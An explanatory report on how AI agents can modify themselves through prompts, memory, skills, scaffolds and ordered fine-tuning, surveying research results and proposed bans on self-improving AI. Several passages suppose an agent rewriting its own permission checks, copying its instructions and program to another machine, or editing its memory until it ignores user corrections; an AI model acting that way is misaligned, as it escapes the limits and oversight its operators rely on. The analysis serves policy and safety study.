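# AI self-modification without editing weights: prompts, memory, scaffolds and fine-tuning services

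## The parts of an AI agent and what it means for one to modify itself

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act over many steps. The model reads something, picks an action such as opening a file or running a command, sees the result and picks the next action. Self-modification is a lasting change to the agent that the agent itself initiates or chooses. The phrase usually brings to mind a system that edits its own weights, the numbers inside the model that are set by training and stay fixed during use. An agent can also rewrite its instructions, its stored notes or the program around the model, and it can order fine-tuning (further training on new examples) from a company that sells it. Anyone who drafts a rule against self-modification has to decide which of these changes the rule covers. A ban that covers only changes to the weights may still allow the others.

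Researchers already use the term "self-modification" for changes that leave the weights alone. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which current models received tools for modifying themselves. In one condition, they had to improve their own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation.

### One agent, taken apart

Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents where each of its parts is stored. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness, also called the scaffold, is the program that calls the model in a loop, gives it tools and checks what it does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, which excludes a model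 that someone calls only once.

Suppose a company sets this assistant to work on one codebase for several weeks. The table is based on Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* and its accompanying pages.

| Part | Location | Who normally writes to it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider's servers | Anthropic | When the user moves to a different model |
| Standing instructions | A system prompt in the program, plus text files in the project, the user's home folder or a folder the employer manages | Anthropic, the user, the employer; Claude on request | For the main text files, at the start of the next session, or when the program re-reads them during a long one |
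| Persistent memory | A folder of text files on the user's machine | Claude; the user can edit or delete | At the start of the next session for the index, on opening for the rest |
| Tools and skills | Built-in tools in the program, skill files in watched folders | Anthropic for the built-in ones; the user and Claude for skill files | Usually within the current session for skill files |
| Scaffold | The installed program and its settings files | Anthropic for the program; the user and the employer for settings | With a new version of the program; for some settings, from the next message |

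The weights are the only part the assistant can't change. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights behind an existing model name and to release any new version under a new name. But it also notes that the machinery that serves the model (the router that passes requests along, the safety classifiers, the logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities) can change at any time, and that these updates occasionally shift behaviour slightly even though the weights stay the same.

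The instruction files are plain text, named CLAUDE.md by default. Users write in them what they would otherwise have to explain repeatedly, such as how to build the project and which naming conventions to follow. Claude can also add to them if the user asks. The program passes the text to the model as a message just after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that there is no guarantee of strict compliance. If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either.

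Memory works differently because the agent chooses what to save. As it works, Claude saves notes it thinks will be useful later, covering the user's preferences, corrections the user has made, the state of the project and where to find outside information. An index file holds one line per note, and the program loads its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever limit comes first, into every new session. Claude opens the full notes when it needs them. Memory is on by default in local sessions, so ordinary users already have an agent that makes lasting, though very mild, changes to itself.

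Skills are files that describe how to do a particular job, and Claude can write these too. One built-in skill checks that an application runs and has Claude record the steps that worked. Later runs follow that record, and if it is saved at the top level of the project, it replaces the version of the skill that Anthropic shipped.

The scaffold controls what the model can do with all this. Instructions influence what Claude attempts, but the program, as Anthropic explains, enforces the permission rules regardless of what the model has read. A rule that denies a tool applies in every mode. Writes to certain protected paths never go through automatically, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass the prompts. These checks matter because Claude can run any command that the user could run from the terminal, and its instructions, notes, skills and settings are all files on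 the same machine. The agent can therefore modify most of its own parts unless a permission check, which is itself part of the agent, stops it.

### The state of an agent, written down

Surveys from 2026 put this anatomy into a short formula. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

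Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p$ for the prompts and instructions, $m$ for the memory and the rules for reading and updating it, $\mathcal{T}$ for the tools, and $g$ for the control logic (routing, scheduling and safety constraints). Ren and colleagues call the whole of $\Sigma$ the scaffold. The narrower sense of the word, which covers only the program and its tools, is more useful for judging rules, because a rule may cover the program but not the memory.

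They write the agent's behaviour as a policy $\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t}(a_t \mid X_t)$: the probability of each action $a_t$, given $X_t$, the passing contents of the current task. Both $\theta$ and $\Sigma$ sit in the subscript, so a change to either can change what the agent does. An update that leaves the model frozen then looks like this:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}_\Sigma\big(\Sigma_{1:t},\ \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\, \Sigma_t,\, \mathcal{C}_t)\big), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$$

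The inner term $\mathcal{E}$ represents running the current agent on some tasks $\mathcal{C}_t$ and collecting its output, such as a proposed edit to the prompt, a tidier memory or a new tool. The outer term $\mathcal{U}_\Sigma$ makes the proposal part of the agent. The equation on the right means that the model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. In a weight update, $\Sigma$ stays fixed instead, and a training procedure turns the agent's output into a new $\theta$.

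An agent can change $\Sigma$ directly by editing a file, but to change $\theta$ it normally produces data or scores for an outside training procedure. Ren and colleagues add that changes to $\Sigma$ are typically faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context, and that they can still alter behaviour substantially.

The parts of an agent work together. Suppose the assistant's memory contains a note that the project's tests need a local database server. The weights supply the ability to understand the note and start a server, the note supplies the fact, the terminal supplies the means, and the permission rules allow the command. If any one of these is missing, the tests fail. Raschka similarly argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many applications the surrounding system matters as much as the model, which helps explain why a model can seem much more capable inside a coding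 agent than in a plain chat window. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement.

A second description, from Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, cuts the agent up slightly differently. Their state has four components: the model parameters $M$, the "cognitive resources" $C$ (prompts, memories, worked examples), the tools $T$ and the architecture $W$. The line between $C$ and $T$ depends on the form of the thing. Text that influences the model by being read belongs to $C$, and code that runs belongs to $T$. A worked example that shows how to call a function is text; the function is a tool. Writing $S$ for the whole state, their update is

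$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

with $\tau$ the record of what the agent did and $r$ the feedback it got. The awkward part is $f$, the procedure that makes the changes. Lin and colleagues observe that pieces of $f$ can themselves belong to $S$, in which case the agent can rewrite the thing that rewrites it.

They also describe weight changes as irreversible, in the sense that nobody can roll them back precisely, whereas anyone can delete a line of text. This seems right for removing one lesson from a trained network, but a developer who kept the old weights file can restore the earlier network by reloading it.

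### Changes that last and changes that pass

Most minute-to-minute changes in an agent's behaviour come from material that builds up during a task, and they don't count as self-modification. A coding session, for example, fills up with files, error messages and half-finished plans, all of which affect the agent's next action. This material is $X_t$ in the formula, and Ren and colleagues leave it out of the agent's configuration because the agent normally discards it when the task ends.

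For the assistant on its weeks-long job, the boundary is the session, because each new one starts with an empty context window (the text the model can see at one time). If the user mentions on Monday that the tests need a database server and nobody writes it down, Claude won't have that information in Tuesday's session. Claude may even lose it on Monday, since the program condenses a long conversation into a summary, which can leave out early instructions. If Claude saves the remark to memory, it will still be available on Tuesday and in three weeks' time.

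The line isn't perfectly sharp. Claude Code also stores the transcript of every conversation on disk, and a user can reopen an old session and continue it. But a fresh session does not read those transcripts, and the program deletes them after a retention period, which doesn't apply to the memory files. A fair working test is whether the change affects later sessions without anyone reintroducing it.

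Changes to an agent's text files can last longer than changes to its weights. Chen and colleagues order the methods in their survey by persistence. Revised answers last only for the episode, weight updates made while the model is in use (test-time training) last for a session, and changes to the harness and its skills accumulate indefinitely.

### Modification, improvement and recursion

An agent can modify itself and get worse. For example, Claude might save a wrong note about the database and make mistakes because of it every day until someone deletes it. Improvement requires a standard, which Chen and colleagues include in their definition. They say a system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where an evaluator (a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater) determines what counts as better.

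*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a small experiment in which an AI coding agent modified its own checking machinery while the model's weights stayed fixed. In each of seven cycles, the agent looked for a fault in that machinery and, if it found one worth fixing, proposed a repair. A human approved four of the changes, one candidate failed its tests, and the agent found nothing worth changing in the last two cycles. The four approved changes are weak evidence of improvement because the system helped write the tests and the one person who approved the changes had also designed the experiment.

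*Recursive* self-improvement also requires each improved version to be better at producing the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is made. A system that only updates its memory under a fixed rule fails this test. Claude Code's recorded checking routine fails it too, because Anthropic, rather than Claude, changed the rule for updating the routine. Anthropic first told Claude to add anything a run had learned, found that this caused frequent conflicts between edited copies of the file, and then restricted Claude to repairing steps that had made a run go wrong. If Claude had revised that rule itself and then made better recordings, the loop would have been modestly recursive.

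Researchers disagree about when self-improvement counts as recursive. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 scheme, which has three levels: self-modification that need not improve the system (such as a computer virus rewriting its own code to avoid detection), "weak" recursive self-improvement within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, and "strong" recursive self-improvement, in which the system gets better at improving itself. The paper judges that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third level. Chen and colleagues instead distinguish systems mainly by whether the evaluator is fixed. They call improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded", no matter how much of its own code the agent rewrites. Improvement becomes open-ended only when the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all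 of the 1,250 papers they collected describe bounded improvement. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses "recursion" more loosely, applying it to a system that rewrites only the layer controlling its memory, while the model and the improvement procedure stay fixed. A legal text that used "recursive self-improvement" without defining it would therefore be ambiguous.

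None of these is the same as a laboratory using AI to build its next model. Chen and colleagues put that case in its own category because the gains build up across systems rather than within one. They summarise a scale from Anthropic that starts with humans writing all the code and ends with "closing the loop", where agents design and train the models that succeed them. When Claude writes training code for a future model, its own weights, notes and tools can all stay unchanged, and the result is a different model that takes over the work. The whole process might well be recursive, with each generation better at building the next, even if no agent in the chain modifies itself.

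### An older definition that ignores location

Theorists defined self-modification before agents of this sort existed. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) splits each action into two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will follow next. In a second version, the action selects the agent's next utility function (its goals). Neither version depends on where the change is stored. The paper's examples include a program that rewrites its source code, a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock.

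The 2016 definition by Everitt and colleagues treats a policy as a mapping from the agent's whole history to an action, so an agent that learns from experience under one unchanging rule has not modified its policy, even though its behaviour changes. An assistant that writes notes and consults them by a fixed procedure could arguably be learning in this ordinary sense rather than modifying itself. Lawmakers who wanted to cover such notes would need a broader definition.

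The definition does capture the agent's future conduct, which is presumably what a rule is meant to control. A weights-only ban holds $\theta$ fixed but leaves $p$, $m$, $\mathcal{T}$ and $g$ free to change, and the agent can often change them itself within a session or two. Such a ban catches nearly everything important if those four can add only a few facts and habits, but very little if they can supply most of what retraining would have supplied.

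## What proposed bans on self-modification actually prohibit

The main proposals to restrict self-improving AI don't forbid changes to weights as such. Weights matter indirectly, for instance when a bill covers only systems that took a great deal of computing power to train. The proposals differ in their trigger, the fact about a system that brings it under the rule. The trigger may be how much training went into the system, whether it writes and runs code, what it can do, or whether it automates AI research. The choice of trigger largely determines which of four routes to self-modification a rule covers: weights, prompts and memory, the scaffold, or fine-tuning that the agent orders from a provider.

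### Training as the trigger

The closest proposal to a weights-only ban is one part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). The bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and prohibit systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of the most advanced systems. This pause, which depends on training, would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules in place.

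The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and developers could not deploy unreleased systems.

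It matters a good deal that the number attaches to the system and not to the individual training run. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Suppose an agent orders a fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens for a model with 100 billion weights:

$$C \approx 6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{7} = 6 \times 10^{18}$$

That is about 1.7 million times below the threshold. A rule that covered only training runs above $10^{25}$ operations would miss this job, and probably every other fine-tuning job that an agent could afford. Under the House bill's definition, a model that exceeded the threshold in its original training stays covered, so even a tiny later run on it would violate the pause. The agent could still order fine-tuning of a smaller model below the threshold and hand its work to that model.

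Whether the ban covers prompts, memory and scaffolds depends on what "modify" means and what counts as the system. If the system is the model alone, "modify" adds little to "train" and "fine-tune", and an agent could freely rewrite its notes and tools during the pause. If the system includes the program and files around the model, an assistant that saves a note about a database server has arguably modified an advanced AI system. The narrower reading seems more likely because the restriction on deployment applies to unreleased systems. This implies that people would go on using the released ones, some of which save notes by default.

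Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, also uses training to define which systems it covers. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a summary of the bill, describes a mandatory federal programme in which the Department of Energy would test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. The version of the bill that Congress.wiki reproduces prohibits anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with the programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The dangers it lists include systems that may modify themselves to get around human control, wherever the change is stored. But the Department would look for this only in systems that qualify by their training, so a modest model with an elaborate, self-written scaffold would not be tested.

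Two American bills mention model weights, but neither makes changing them an offence. Hawley's bill would require developers to disclose weights along with other internal materials, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly want the National Security Agency to recommend ways to protect weights from foreign theft, as ExecutiveGov explains in *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*. Their bill also lists "self-directed improvement" among the abilities that make a model worth protecting.

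Representative Ro Khanna has said his Human Control Over AI Act targets AI that "can train itself". Taken literally, the phrase covers an agent that updates its own weights and perhaps one that pays a company to update them. It doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its own instructions, because that involves no training.

### Writing and running code

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face oppose building "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They argue that complete freedom to create and run code could let a system override human control.

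They arrive at this line by sorting agents into five levels according to what the model decides:

- At the lowest level the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
- A "router" chooses between branches that a programmer wrote.
- A model that makes tool calls chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
- A multi-step agent also controls whether the loop continues.
- A fully autonomous agent creates new code and executes it.

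In a multi-step agent, a person still determines which functions exist. At the top level that last piece of control goes too.

This describes the scaffold route well, because an agent that can add or remove functions in the program around it controls what it will be able to do later. The other routes mostly fall outside the description. An agent that edits its system prompt or memory is writing text. One that orders fine-tuning through a developer-supplied function is making a tool call, which is two levels below the prohibited level, even though the result is a new set of weights.

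The rule also covers code that has nothing to do with self-modification. It treats a script that renames holiday photos the same as one that deletes the agent's own permission checks, because the agent wrote and ran both. The table of levels omits the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" and requires only that the agent create and execute new code, so an ordinary coding assistant such as Claude Code already counts as fully autonomous. Under the wording that includes the phrase, it doesn't count as long as its permission rules hold and it can't rewrite them. That wording is a much better rule because it depends on whether the agent can change its own limits.

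Mitchell and colleagues base their conclusion that risk rises as users give up control on a review of product descriptions and earlier research, organised by the values at stake (safety, privacy, accuracy and others). They ran no experiment comparing agents just below the boundary with agents just above it, so their argument supports caution about autonomy in general more strongly than it supports this exact boundary.

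### What the system can do

The 2024 Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement doesn't specify where the improvement has to happen, so it covers improvements made through prompts, memory, scaffolds and fine-tuning services.

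The ban covers only changes that "improve" the agent, which leaves out changes that make it worse or merely different. An agent that edits its instructions to ignore its user has not clearly improved. The exception for approved changes limits the ban further, and it leaves open how specific the approval must be. Someone who leaves an assistant's memory feature on has given some approval, but hardly for each note the assistant will save over the following month.

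The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026. It is more a call for negotiation than a draft rule, so it contains little operative language to test.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives nine concrete examples of red lines. One is a ban on self-replication, under which AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", but none covers self-modification or self-improvement. The group stresses that listing a red line does not mean advocating it as regulation.

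The group's criteria for a good red line suggest why self-modification would make a poor one. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, violations should cause severe harm that people plainly find unacceptable, and the line should apply everywhere. An assistant that records how to start a project's tests has modified itself without harming anyone. Self-replication fits these criteria better, but it is a different act, because an agent that rewrites its own instructions in place makes no copy. An agent that can't touch the weights on the provider's servers might still copy its notes, instructions and program to a second machine and call the same model from there. It is unclear from the example whether that counts as a copy of the agent.

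The permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill also depends on what a system can do. It covers any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The ban would therefore apply to a system that reached this point by rewriting its scaffold, as well as to one that a laboratory had retrained.

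*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives a broader definition that also covers systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. Under this wording, which the announcement omits, a frozen model could be banned before anyone had built the scaffold that made it dangerous.

### Automating AI research

The bill's list of precursors to superintelligence is the part closest to recursive self-improvement. Del Schlangen quotes the text in a November 2026 article for the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of the six, and the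 ban on deployment includes use inside the company that made the system. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

Here too, it doesn't matter how a system gains the capacity. If a frozen model can run AI research only because of the scaffold around it, the model and scaffold together have the capacity. But as a test for self-modification, the trigger is both too broad and too narrow. It covers a system that designs other models but never alters itself, while leaving out an agent that rewrites its memory until it disregards its user's corrections, unless that agent also shows one of the listed traits.

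Some of Casar's descriptions of the bill's target don't match this text. In the sponsors' announcement, he describes halting "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which suggests replacement, whereas the text's "greatly accelerate" would include a tool that makes human researchers much faster. He told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. That explanation would exclude a laboratory whose staff still choose the experiments, but the quoted text might cover it.

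In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, but that bill doesn't define recursive self-improvement, and researchers disagree about what the term covers. If the skinny bill didn't define it either, a court would have to choose a definition.

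A milder proposal uses the same trigger to require monitoring. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act to track how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own. One reason, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* from Whitesides' office, is that the most advanced systems in the laboratories are not always the ones the public sees. A vague trigger is much less of a problem for monitoring than for a criminal prohibition, because a company that is wrongly classified has to do some paperwork rather than face prosecution.

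The table sets the main texts against the four routes. "Depends" means that the answer turns on an ambiguity in the wording.

| Text | Trigger | Agent changes its weights | Prompts and memory | Scaffold | Ordered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar pause | At least $10^{25}$ training operations | Yes | Depends on "system" | Depends on "system" | Yes, for a covered model |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Writing and running code beyond set constraints | If the agent writes the training code | No | Yes | Not through a supplied tool |
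| Beijing statement | Ability to copy or improve itself without approval | Yes | Yes, if an improvement | Yes, if an improvement | Yes, if an improvement |
| World Economic Forum example | Making copies of itself | No | No | No | Depends on "copies" |
| Sanders–Casar precursor ban | Capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | If the capacity results | If the capacity results | If the capacity results | If the capacity results |
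| Whitesides–Harrigan bill | Ability to do AI research alone | Monitoring only | Monitoring only | Monitoring only | Monitoring only |

### Narrow triggers and broad ones

The argument for tying a rule to training is mostly that such a rule is easier to enforce. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations needs a large number of specialised chips working for a long time, and few firms can pay for that. An inspector can estimate the number of operations from the hardware and the running time, without judging what the model might do. The rule therefore fits the World Economic Forum group's demand for clarity. It also leaves out ordinary users, who edit notes and scripts on far too many private machines for a regulator to check each edit.

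The drawback is that the trigger measures training operations rather than the danger itself. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI systems that take over AI research and speed up progress without new hardware. It names network architectures, training methods, data and the scaffolding around AI systems as possible sources of the gains. A limit on training operations doesn't capture any gains from scaffolding. It also becomes less effective whenever better methods produce the same ability with less computation, and an annual adjustment can only partly correct for this.

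A broad trigger can ban systems already in use, which is Schlangen's main complaint about the Sanders–Casar bill. In the bill, "greatly" qualifies "accelerate" but not "automate", so a system that automates AI research would be banned however small the effect. The sponsors state in their announcement that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Schlangen argues that the bill would make today's leading models illegal. Those models may also already meet the "greatly accelerate" test. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI use within research. He grants that people could dispute whether a doubling is "great".

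The bill's defenders could argue that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it, from choosing the question to judging the result, and that a press release is weak evidence of what a statute means. But a company's lawyers would not want to rely much on that reading, because individuals face up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Schlangen notes that a conviction requires only recklessness, not intent. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, this liability would fall on certain company decision-makers and on unaffiliated individuals. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, but a defendant or jury would find it hard to assess the risk that a trait "could lead to" something that does not exist yet.

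He also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This seems the weakest of his points. Regulators license reactors and aircraft on the same basis, and the World Economic Forum group argues that penalties after the event may not be enough when the stakes are high. The sponsors also believe that current systems are already too dangerous to develop further, so for them, covering those systems is the purpose of the bill. The objection about vagueness holds even if the sponsors are right about the danger, because a ban that nobody can apply predictably will deter some harmless work and fail to stop some dangerous work.

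None of this is close to becoming law. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in November 2026, and they lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the proposal as unlikely to pass under Republican control. President Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, which the bill would effectively require. Some Democrats want to try again. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original backers, has called for a pause and a ban to be her party's top priority "on day 1".

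## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and memory

A rule about training would probably miss several routes to self-modification. The easiest is for an agent to rewrite its instructions or notes, because it only has to write some text and save it. Prompt optimisation changes an agent's standing instructions until the agent scores better on a set of tasks. A memory loop stores lessons from finished tasks for the agent to read during later ones. Researchers have used each method to raise frozen models' scores by several percentage points, and occasionally by much more, but the gains are less reliable when the tasks change.

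### How the prompt loop works

OPRO and Promptbreeder, both from 2023, established the basic idea of having a language model propose new prompts and keeping the ones that score well. A more developed version comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. It starts with a system that contains one or more prompts, a set of training tasks, a way to score the results and a budget of rollouts (a rollout is one attempt at a task, including the scoring). The goal is to find the prompts $\Pi$ that give the highest expected score while the weights $\Theta$ stay fixed:

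$$\Pi^* = \arg\max_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m)\big] \quad \text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole system, $x$ is a task drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{T}$, $m$ is the marking material (such as the correct answer) and $\mu$ is the score, between 0 and 1. The search goes like this:

1. The program picks one of the prompt versions it has collected so far and runs it on a few training tasks.
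2. It records the model's reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads the prompt together with this record, works out which instructions led to the failures and writes a new version.
4. The program runs the new version on the same few tasks and discards it if the average score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, the program tests the new version on a separate validation set and adds it to the collection.
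6. When the budget runs out, the program returns the version with the best average on the validation set.

Most of the learning happens in step 3. Reinforcement learning usually reduces an attempt to a single number, so a program that failed to compile gets a zero. GEPA also gives the model the error message, so the model can write an instruction that addresses the error.

If the program always picks the version with the best average in step 1, it tends to find one good idea and then use the rest of its budget failing to refine it. GEPA instead keeps every version that does best on at least one validation task and picks among these at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this raised the average on four tasks by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 points when always picking the version with the best average.

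The resulting prompts read like a manual. One step in a question-answering system began with a one-line instruction to turn a question and a summary into a search query. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini runs to about a page. It includes the guidance that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, so the new query should target whatever is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

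In these experiments, a fixed program ran the loop and the model only supplied the wording. Self-modification requires the agent to initiate the change, and whether it did so here is debatable. But the code is public, and if an agent with a terminal ran it on its own instruction file, there would be little doubt that the agent had initiated the change.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

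Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times, and training then adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task, while GEPA used far fewer. The scores are percentages.

| Task | What it tests | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
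|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | Checking claims against documents | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Delegating work without leaking private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
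| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, by 19 points on HotpotQA and by less than one on LiveBench-Math. GRPO scored six points higher on AIME-2025, or roughly two problems out of 30. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, and needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts.

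This is good evidence that rewriting a prompt can achieve as much as a modest training run, but weaker evidence that prompts beat training in general. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects with GRPO use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so it may have been well short of what a longer or better-tuned run would reach. The GRPO runs in the table trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights) instead of the full model, but Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained all the weights.

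The prompts also carried over to another model. Prompts that GEPA had developed entirely on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12.19 points when GEPA worked on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. An agent that stores its improvements as text can therefore keep much of their benefit when its operator switches to a different model, even one whose weights only the provider can access.

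### Skills and lessons kept between tasks

Memory loops don't need a separate optimisation phase, because the agent learns while it does its ordinary work. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by calling GPT-4 over the internet, with no access to the model's weights. The agent writes a short program for each new job, such as crafting a stone shovel, and runs it. If the program fails, the agent sends the error back to GPT-4 and tries again, for up to four rounds. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the job is done. If it is, the agent stores the program in a library under a description of its purpose. For each later job, it retrieves the five most relevant programs and can build on them.

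With this library, the agent reached iron tools after an average of 21 calls to the model, against 29 without it. The library made no real difference for wooden and stone tools, presumably because there was little to build on yet. Wang and colleagues then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar jobs. It completed each job in all three attempts, and it was faster with the library than without. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had failed all 12 of its attempts at these jobs, and it then succeeded in four of 12 attempts. These figures are rough, with only three attempts per job, but they show one agent benefiting from skills that another had written.

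ReasoningBank stores advice where Voyager stored programs. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, start with an empty memory and give the agent a series of tasks without ever providing the correct answers. For each task, the agent:

1. searches its memory for the past tasks most similar to the new one and adds the lessons from them to its system instruction;
2. attempts the task;
3. has a language model judge whether the attempt succeeded;
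4. writes several new lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself;
5. adds these to the memory.

Step 1 makes memory hard to distinguish from instructions. A lesson may be stored in a database for weeks, but when the agent retrieves it, the model reads it alongside the operator's instructions. A legal text that restricted changes to the system prompt but exempted memory would be hard to apply to this design.

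On WebArena, a collection of tasks on realistic websites, the memory raised success rates from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the gains were about half as large, at 4.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 for Pro. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on WebArena's shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

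A memory that only grows will eventually need condensing, which can make it useless. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the model rewrote its entire memory after every task. By step 60 the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

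ACE, the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, stores the memory as separate entries, each with counters for how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. The model proposes small additions and corrections, and ordinary code merges them, so no single step can erase everything. They report average gains over strong alternatives of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% in finance.

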